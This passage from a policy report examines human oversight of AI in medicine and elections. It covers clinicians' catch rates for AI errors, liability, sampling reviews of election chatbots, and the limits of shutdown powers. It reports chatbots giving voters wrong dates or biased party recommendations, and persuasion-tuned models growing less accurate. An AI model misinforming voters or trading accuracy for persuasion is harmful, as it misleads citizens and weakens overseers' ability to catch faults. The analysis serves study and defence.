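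The Italian provision covers both image analysis and explained recommendations, so no maker can avoid it by improving its explanations. It leaves the decision to the doctor but sets almost no rules for how the doctor makes it. It does not require that the doctor see the reasons for a recommendation or have a set amount of time, or that anyone record disagreements. A radiologist who accepts all 200 of the day's AI findings has still formally made 200 decisions. Italian patients must rely on ordinary medical law and the AI Act, whose duties do not yet apply, for the conditions that would make those decisions meaningful.

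### Who pays when the advice is wrong?

No general rule protects a doctor for following AI or for overriding it. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice normally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused harm. If a radiologist dismisses a shadow that the software rated 71% likely to be cancer, a court will ask whether a competent radiologist could have dismissed it. The court will apply the same test if she orders a biopsy because of the software and it injures the patient.

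The two risks may not be equal. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had roughly 2,000 American adults judge invented malpractice cases. When AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more reasonable for accepting the advice. Doctors did not get a similar benefit from rejecting advice to give nonstandard care. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, participants were more likely to side with the patient when a radiologist missed an abnormality that AI had found than when no AI was involved.

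The participants were members of the public reading short summaries, not jurors who had heard expert witnesses. Still, a radiologist who knows that the software records every finding she dismisses has a reason to dismiss fewer. Some of the findings she keeps will be false alarms, leading to needless scans and biopsies. Liability can therefore encourage clinicians to defer to the software, which oversight is supposed to prevent.

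Critics object more broadly that oversight duties shift blame to the person with the least control over the system. The radiologist did not choose the software, set its threshold for marking a shadow or decide how many scans she must read in an hour. If the law always treats the decision as hers, the company and the hospital can both blame her when something goes wrong, making her the "liability sponge" that Elish and Hwang warned about.

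The best argument for holding the clinician responsible is that she does control part of the decision. She may be the only person who has seen both the scan and the patient's notes, and patients would lose an important protection if nobody were accountable for ignoring them. Others can be responsible too, as when a hospital is liable for impossible workloads or a manufacturer for a defective product.

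This works only if patients can hold those other defendants liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive should help, because it treats software as a product and makes it easier to prove a defect in technically complex cases. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims against a negligent hospital still depend on national law. In the United States, courts have not consistently accepted that software is a product, so the doctor remains the more familiar defendant.

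The insurance cases show that blame can extend beyond the person who signs a refusal. The patients sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, not the doctors whose names were on the refusals, and the judges relied on what the companies had promised about who would decide. A comparable approach in hospitals would hold the radiologist responsible for errors that a competent colleague could have found with the same time and information, and the hospital or the manufacturer responsible for the rest.

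## How often do clinicians catch AI errors?

In recent experiments where researchers knew which AI outputs were wrong, clinicians corrected about one-fifth to three-fifths of the errors. The rate depended on the clinicians' experience, the kind of error and whether they would have known the right answer without the AI. Clinicians in several of these experiments also made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

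Some researchers test clinicians by planting errors in AI advice, which lets them control the number and severity of the errors. Others run a real system on old cases where a biopsy, a follow-up or an expert panel has settled the answer, and study the mistakes the system makes. A catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing how clinicians do on the same cases without AI, because a radiologist who misses a tumour that the software also missed might have missed it anyway.

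### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 to test how well AI-trained doctors cope with bad advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

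Physicians offered unaltered ChatGPT advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty advice averaged 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second group. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on sound advice, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Even that figure may overstate their ability to catch errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the second group probably never saw the errors.

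Physicians in the trial were still vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of training, which is probably more than many hospitals would offer. Since all of them had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to give overseers the necessary training, but a hospital could not safely assume that a course is enough.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), repeated the design with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Physicians who also saw a warning about each recommendation's reliability scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. Those without the warning had evidently accepted some errors that it could have helped them find.

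Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a different task, in which a doctor edits and sends text written by AI. Twenty primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists three of these errors: a mistake in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth draft dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

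In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four, and only five noticed the problem in the reply about the child. Yet 90% of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy, and 75% considered them safe to use.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent any one faulty draft unedited. So for every error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of a genuine review would have accepted those doctors' work. The study did not have other doctors write replies from scratch, so it can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot without a draft.

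### Experience helps, but experts still miss errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provided an early model for experiments with planted errors. The researchers told 27 radiologists that an AI system would suggest a rating for each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, but they supplied the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

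| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the catch rates. The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still misjudged most of the mammograms that came with an incorrect suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were also especially likely to follow the supposed AI when it exaggerated how suspicious a mammogram looked. The middle column implies a false override rate of about 18–20%, which is the share of mammograms with a correct suggestion that radiologists still rated wrongly.

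Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with unaided reading. The fall of up to 60 points may therefore exaggerate the harm, because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions could also have been harder to rate.

Later experiments confirm that wrong advice lowers accuracy, though often by less. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray examinations before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. A study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also found that accuracy was lower with wrong advice than without AI.

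Radiologists don't necessarily accept AI errors more often when the errors are subtler. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly moved 30% of an AI system's mammogram ratings by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that in what appears to be the same study, from Milan, readers followed the altered advice in about a third of cases. That is less deference than Dratsch and colleagues found, although a reader who rejects a wrong rating may still choose another wrong one.

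Other studies support the finding about experience. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training had much lower odds of being swayed by the AI. The sample was small, and the residents read written descriptions rather than images. But a British study of breast-screening staff shows that people with long experience can be swayed too.

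### Missed cancers and false alarms

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, each read the same 60 mammograms twice. They first worked alone, then six weeks later used a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas and scores each one. The researchers did not plant any errors, but they chose many cases that the tool had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms.

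When the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer pauses on these images, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47, which suggests that readers searched less when the software found nothing.

False alarms had the opposite effect. The readers correctly cleared 21% of these cancer-free cases when working alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. With the AI, only two did, although the software had marked three areas, which it scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. These low scores may have reassured the readers.

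Readers caught 39% of the cancers the AI missed and 39% of its false alarms, even though the AI had made them much worse at finding those cancers and better at dismissing those false alarms. A hospital that measured only the catch rate would not see this difference. Part of the change could come from the order of the readings, since all the readers had seen the mammograms before they used the AI.

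Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should prioritise reducing misses, because people can dismiss false alarms. However, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, so software that marked everything faintly suspicious would slow the whole clinic.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), pathologists did better at catching cancers that an AI system had missed. Eight French pathologists examined 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI gave each slide a diagnosis and a confidence score. It missed the cancer on six of the 39 cancer slides, so the eight pathologists had 48 chances between them to correct it. They made the correct diagnosis in 29 of those readings (60%).

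The AI probably did not cause most of the remaining 19 errors, because the pathologists appear to have found the cancer in only five of those cases when they worked alone. Across all the cancer slides, the AI raised their detection rate from 82.7% to 88.8%, but missing those five cancers would have been serious for real patients. The AI had given all six slides a low confidence score, which the less experienced pathologists did not take into account. Some of them accepted a benign or mildly abnormal diagnosis, while the specialists who made errors at least recognised severe abnormalities.

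### What the doctor would have decided alone

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated the errors that doctors could have recognised from those they could not. Their system, CORA, answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

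CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but its answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those 92, the physician had first answered correctly, and in 31 of the 48 (65%) they kept the right answer. In the other 44, the physician had also been wrong at first and, going by the published counts, none of them then found the right answer. The physicians therefore caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors (34%), although they had answered 52% of the same questions correctly before seeing its advice.

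The 44 shared errors limit what review can achieve. Telling doctors to trust software less might have saved some of the 17 right answers they abandoned, but it would not have given them knowledge they lacked. To prevent the shared errors, a hospital needs a better system or a better-informed reviewer.

The cited sources were useful when CORA was right but harmful when it was wrong. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. These figures don't prove that the sources changed their minds, because CORA's answer might have already persuaded them and led them to judge the sources more favourably.

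This still casts some doubt on the American rule that exempts some software from device regulation if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. These physicians reviewed the sources one by one, under instructions to judge them separately from the answer, but a plausible source for a wrong answer can pass that review.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, show how advice can sway a doctor who neither accepts nor rejects it outright. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI system's estimate. Some laboratory tests need at least 25% tumour cells to work reliably, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

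On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 20% and the AI then estimates 40%. If the expert moves halfway, to 30%, her answer is now wrong, even though she never accepted the AI's number.

After faulty AI advice, the experts changed a correct estimate to a wrong one in about 7% of all their assisted readings. Because that total includes readings where the AI was right, the figure doesn't show how often experts caught the AI's errors. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did make experts rely more on the AI, and their mistakes were further from the truth. A hospital that sets a fast pace could therefore expose patients to worse reversals even if the number of reversals doesn't rise.

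### Heart traces, prescriptions and AI-written notes

Evidence from other kinds of clinical work is older or less complete. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases. This implies that they caught about 75% of the errors, a higher rate than in the newer experiments. Even so, about 10% of the cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

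In another study that *Black Box Warning* cites, incorrect alerts from electronic prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. The tasks included reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs. Much of the software followed fixed rules, so the figure may not apply to a language model that can generate arguments for its recommendation.

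Catch rates are harder to measure for AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in 2024, and physicians checked 356 of those notes for invented facts, omissions and other errors. The results can help a clinic estimate how safe the drafts are, but they don't provide a catch rate, because they leave out any errors the checking physician missed. Measuring the catch rate would require notes with known errors, or a second check against a recording of the consultation.

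### When clinicians ignore correct advice

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study rejected good advice about as often as they accepted bad advice. When their first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they rejected CORA's answer in 36% of cases. They caught 31 of CORA's wrong answers but ended up with a wrong answer on 67 of the 644 questions that CORA had got right, a false override rate of about 10%. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, five points more than the physicians scored with its help.

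That comparison comes from multiple-choice questions, where doctors could not examine a patient or get any information that CORA didn't have. In a clinic, some of their disagreements with CORA might be better founded. But the comparison shows why an inspector shouldn't take every override as evidence of good oversight.

The French pathologists showed a similar pattern. They disagreed with the AI in 32% of cases, but only about 30% of those disagreements corrected an AI error. In about 15 readings, they called a slide severely abnormal but not cancerous when the AI had correctly identified cancer, usually with high confidence.

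Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays and found that the predictions did not reliably improve the radiologists' assessments. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight compared with their own readings. They also treated the predictions too much like independent second opinions, although both were based on the same X-ray.

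Clinicians can show automation bias and still give AI too little weight. If the true figure in the tumour-cell example had been 40%, the expert who moved from 20% to 30% would have relied on the AI too little. Moving halfway towards the AI's answer does harm when the AI is wrong and wastes part of its advice when it is right. To do better, she would need to know whether the AI was right in that case.

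The effect of AI also varies widely among doctors. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists across 15 chest X-ray tasks. AI improved some radiologists' work and worsened others', and years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools didn't reliably predict which. The result from Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience helps doctors resist planted errors, but a hospital can't reliably identify its best reviewers from these characteristics.

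A Swedish trial with about 55,000 women provides some evidence from screening practice, outside the laboratory. AI read each mammogram alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that radiologists recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the trial raised concerns that radiologists agreed too often with wrong flags and too seldom with correct ones.

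Scepticism towards AI can also help clinicians catch its errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either a person or an AI system. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

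Physicians' stated trust is similarly unreliable in both directions. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' trust in AI outputs with the outputs' accuracy. For a reasoning model without agentic features, it reports that physicians trusted incorrect outputs at a rate of 27.4% and distrusted correct ones at a rate of 52.9%. These figures measure willingness to rely on an answer, not how often physicians catch errors, but they give little support to the idea that doctors mainly need to be more suspicious.

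### Catch rates compared

The table lists the studies from which we can calculate or estimate a catch rate. The third column shows how often the same clinicians were right on the same cases without AI.

| Study and task | Wrong AI outputs | Right without AI | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: 27 radiologists, mammograms | 12 of 40, planted | Not measured | 20%, 25% and 46%, by rising experience | 18–20% |
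| Biro and colleagues: 20 doctors, draft messages | 4 of 18 | Not measured | 33% | Not reported |
| Chanda and colleagues: 46 physicians, dermatology questions | 92 of 736 decisions, real | 52% | 34% | 10% |
| Taib and colleagues: 10 readers, missed cancers | 14 of 60, real | 71% | 39% | Not reported |
| Taib and colleagues: 10 readers, false alarms | 14 of 60, real | 21% | 39% | Not reported |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues: 8 pathologists, larynx cancers | 6 of 39, real | Not reported | 60% | About 6% |
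| Qazi and colleagues: 22 physicians given faulty advice, written cases | 3 of 6, planted | Not measured | About 62%, estimated | Not reported |
| Study in *Black Box Warning*: clinicians, heart traces | Wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation | Not reported | About 75% | Not reported |

The results contradict an assumption behind many oversight rules, that a qualified person who sees a wrong output will usually correct it. The rows cannot be used to rank the professions, however, because the tasks differ too much. For example, a clinician can be wrong in more ways when choosing one of several categories on a mammogram scale than when deciding whether a slide shows cancer.

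### How far the results apply to hospitals

Most of these experiments are small. The British mammography study had ten participants, and the 60% catch rate for larynx cancer is based on six slides. Even in Chanda and colleagues' larger study, physicians kept 65% of their correct answers, with a plausible range of 51% to 78%. The figures are good evidence that clinicians miss many errors, but not a reliable guide to the exact rate in any one hospital.

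The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a useful product should be. Errors made up 30% of the main set in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 47% in Taib and colleagues' and half of the altered advice in Qazi and colleagues'. By contrast, in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial, the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

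That result is reassuring about total harm, which depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often people notice, but less so about pathologists' vigilance. The 12 harmful readings were a tenth of the AI's errors, and the count doesn't show how often pathologists reached the right diagnosis in the other 108. Clinicians who seldom see an error may also stop looking for one, so catch rates could be lower in ordinary practice than in experiments with many errors.

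Several of the AI systems studied are now old, including ChatGPT-4o and Llama-4 Scout (the model behind CORA's answers in the physician study), which both have much stronger successors. A better model should make fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder for a doctor to spot. Studies that plant errors partly avoid this problem because researchers control the errors, but planted errors may look different from those a new model would make.

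Mistakes in these simulations could not harm patients, so some participants may have taken less care than they would at work. Others may have taken more because they knew researchers were watching. Several experiments also made participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which many clinical tools do not. Doctors reading a written case also cannot ask the patient another question, which might reveal an error in real life.

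Familiarity with AI could also change the results. The British readers had limited experience with AI tools, and the study tested only one manufacturer's software (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). In an accompanying editorial, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update. Clauser recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on mammograms representative of its own patients. A hospital could use the same mammograms to test how often its radiologists notice the software's errors.

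## How can AI that advises or persuades voters be overseen?

AI that advises or persuades voters usually reaches them directly, whereas in most of the medical examples a clinician sees the AI's output before it affects a patient. The EU treats three kinds of these systems as high-risk: AI that targets political advertisements, chatbots that promote a party or candidate, and AI voter advice applications.

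A popular system may hold hundreds of thousands of conversations a day, so no team could check every output before voters see it. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require this, because it lets the amount of oversight depend on the risks and the context. Overseers can test a system before release, read a sample of its conversations, agree in advance which results will make them step in, and switch the system off during the campaign. They would have less to do if voters could spot errors themselves.

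### Can voters catch the errors?

A voter who asks a chatbot when registration closes usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell a wrong date from the right one. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six AI models 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). In English, 12% of the answers were wrong or outdated. Another 16% were correct but left out something the voter needed, such as a deadline. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late.

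Typical voters may see fewer errors than the study found, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes and reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards of the consumer apps. The choice of chatbot also matters, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to 64%. That gap is approximate because the researchers asked each question only once.

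Estimates of the error rate vary widely. Nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error in Forum AI's test, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The testers asked different questions and probably counted different things as errors. An overseer who wants to act when errors exceed 2% has to define an error first. Voters get little help in spotting a bad answer. Many of the wrong or biased answers in Forum AI's test sounded confident, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). States United's *AI and Elections* found in two rounds of tests that leading AI platforms did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website, where they could have checked the answers.

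These tests measured the answers, not whether voters believed them. Persuasion experiments come closer to measuring belief. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Donald Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one promoting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about ten points.

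Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate. This suggests that participants did not reliably notice and discount false claims.

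The participants had agreed to talk to an AI, whereas a voter can close a party's chatbot after one sentence. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* discusses British trials in which people learned roughly as much about political issues from a chatbot as from searching the internet. That is a good reason not to ban chatbots from discussing politics, but it does not help voters when a chatbot gives them the wrong deadline.

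### What an overseer can do with each system

Suppose a campaign has 40 advertisements and uses software to decide which of several million people see each one. An overseer can read all 40 before they run, but she can't review millions of deliveries. She can instead limit the audience in advance, compare who is seeing each advertisement by region and age, and pause any whose audience looks wrong. For example, an accurate advertisement about long queues at polling stations could discourage people from voting if it mainly reached districts that support the other party, and she would notice that pattern only in the audience totals.

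An overseer can check one clear rule in the EU's Political Advertising Regulation, which bars campaigns from targeting people online by profiling them on sensitive data such as religion or health. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025 because of the regulation, so the overseer will do much of this checking on other platforms.

A persuasion chatbot writes new text for each voter, so nobody can approve its words beforehand. But the provider can test how often the chatbot invents facts about opponents. It should test the version the party will use, because experiments suggest that instructions to be more persuasive can reduce accuracy. The provider can also stop the chatbot from answering questions on some subjects. If a voter asks where to vote, the system could show a link to the election authority instead of generating an answer.

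An AI voter advice application is easier to test because some right answers are known in advance. For example, a voter who agrees with a party on every question should normally see that party first. A traditional tool, which uses a static questionnaire with fixed scoring, is easier still to test because anyone who knows the scoring rule can recalculate its results. The European Commission notes that such a tool is not an AI system, so the AI Act's oversight duties do not apply to it.

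Developers can also give reviewers less to check by limiting the AI's sources. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally use a curated and verified database, not the whole internet. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes such a tool, built on data from the nonpartisan website Ballotpedia. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used it rated it as accurate and unbiased. Their ratings are weak evidence of its accuracy and neutrality because most of them could not have known whether it was either. However, reviewers could compare its answers with a fixed set of facts.

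### What a day's sample would find

Suppose a voter advice application has 500,000 conversations with users a day, and 20 reviewers each read 100 of them. Together they read 2,000 a day, or 0.4%. Reading every conversation would take 5,000 reviewers.

Suppose the application has a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000, such as telling a voter that a party has withdrawn when it has not. The fault misinforms 50 people a day. Each sampled conversation has a 0.9999 chance of being free of it, so the chance that all 2,000 are free of it is 0.9999 to the power of 2,000, or about 82%. The fault therefore has only about an 18% chance of appearing in the day's sample.

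| How common the fault is | Voters affected each day | Chance that it appears in one day's sample | Chance that it appears within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 conversations | 500 | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 18% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 2% | 45% |

The team would need 15 days to have a 95% chance of reading a conversation with the 1-in-10,000 fault, and by then the fault would have misinformed 750 people. That chance depends more on the number of conversations the team reads than on the share. If the 500,000 users were spread over a 30-day campaign, the team would read 12% of all conversations, but its chance of reading one with the fault on a given day would still be about 18%.

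Reviewers may also sample a faulty conversation and miss the fault. If they recognised it only half the time, the daily chance of catching it would fall to about 10%.

The team is much more likely to draw a faulty conversation if it knows where to look. Suppose the fault occurs only in conversations in a minority language, which make up 1% of the total. One in 100 of those conversations is then faulty, and if the team takes 500 of its 2,000 conversations from that group, its chance of drawing at least one faulty conversation in a day rises above 99%. Language is a sensible place to start, since in the American test de la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones.

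Sampling intrudes on voters' privacy, because the reviewers would be reading what people privately told a machine about their politics. The provider should at least remove names and other identifying details first. This work is also hard for outsiders to do. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* says that its research improved the election safeguards of Microsoft's Copilot in German, but that poor access to data greatly restricted its study of other chatbots.

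### Bias that no single conversation reveals

Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, whatever the user asked. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the far-right PVV and 25% for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. AlgoSoc notes that some other parties hardly ever came first, even for voters whose views matched theirs perfectly.

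A reviewer who read one of these conversations would have seen a right-leaning voter receive a right-leaning recommendation, which looks reasonable. The fault shows only when someone compares many recommendations with the correct ones. An overseer could test the application every night with 200 invented voters for each party, and suspend its recommendations if any party came first for fewer than, say, 90% of its own supporters. Setting that threshold before the campaign would also protect her from accusations that she intervened because of who was losing.

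Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports, from research at MIT, that chatbots' answers can differ between users, so the invented voters need varied accounts and ways of asking. The Dutch authority preferred a simpler solution and asked chatbot companies to prevent people from using their systems for voting advice. That makes sense for general chatbots, which weren't designed to give such advice, but it wouldn't work for voter advice applications, because giving it is their purpose.

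### Who switches the system off?

In February 2026, Dutch local media reported that AI voting aids were recommending parties that weren't standing in the coming municipal elections. Most of the reports concerned keus.nl, which used Anthropic's Claude. Its maker took it offline within about a week, calling it an interesting experiment that still had too many flaws, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026).

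The system stopped only because its maker was willing to stop it. The interior minister, Heerma (2026), told parliament five days before the vote that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable or opaque AI voting aids.

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems will have to let overseers stop them safely, and deployers will have to suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk. Neither duty sets a deadline in hours, and even a week's delay matters in a campaign. A party also has a reason to delay switching off its own chatbot, because doing so loses it a means of winning votes. It would be wise for the party to write down beforehand when the chatbot must go offline, for example on the same day that it is confirmed to have given even one wrong voting date, and to let the overseer switch it off without asking the campaign manager.

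The company that supplies the underlying model may also be able to shut a chatbot down. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits political advertisements on its platform and the use of its products for large-scale campaign messaging. OpenAI says it monitors for abuse and can cut off a user's access. Cutting off access could stop a harmful persuasion chatbot that a party wanted to keep running, but this ability also gives a private company considerable power over campaigns.

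### Complaints about political posts

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires human involvement when platforms decide complaints about how they moderate political content. If a platform removes a candidate's video or suspends her account, Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small platforms are generally exempt.

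Software may still make the original decision alone, so a user who never complains may never get a human review. Article 20(6) does not specify what the staff must read or how long they should take. Its ban on solely automated decisions implies that a person must contribute to each decision on a complaint, whereas "supervision" alone could mean a manager watching a largely automated process. Courts could draw on case law on the GDPR, which also uses the word "solely", and ask whether the person's contribution is meaningful.

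Little is known about how well this review works for political posts. Platforms must publish the number of complaints, the median time they take to decide them and how often they reverse a decision. These figures don't measure how many wrong removals reviewers upheld. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not let users explain their case or submit evidence. Meta disputed this. If the Commission is right, a reviewer could uphold the removal of a campaign video without learning that it was satire. Platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" manner, but restoring a candidate's video after the election would do little to help her campaign.

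The rule covers platforms' decisions about users' posts and accounts, so it does not help voters whom a chatbot has misled. The Dutch regulator ACM supervised platforms under the Digital Services Act during the March 2026 municipal elections, according to its *Terugblik op de invulling van de Digital Services Coordinator (DSC) rol*, but nobody had the power to act against keus.nl.

### Should officials oversee political persuasion?

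Campaigns exist to persuade people, and their arguments are often one-sided. If officials could decide that a party's chatbot was too misleading, the government might use that power against its opponents. Similarly, the Dutch minister Heerma said the state has kept out of voting aids because it must stay neutral in elections. Heerma was nevertheless investigating whether the state should help make them reliable.

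Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it assigns oversight to providers and deployers, so officials do not read the conversations or approve the arguments. The European Commission's draft guidelines call political influencing legitimate and say the high-risk label is not meant to restrict it.

This answers only part of the objection, because officials still enforce the duties, and an official who can order a chatbot offline a week before the vote has real power over the campaign. The Act limits this danger by requiring member states to assign enforcement to data protection authorities or to bodies that meet the same conditions of independence. If oversight were left to a party's own staff instead, they would have little reason to report a false claim that is winning votes.

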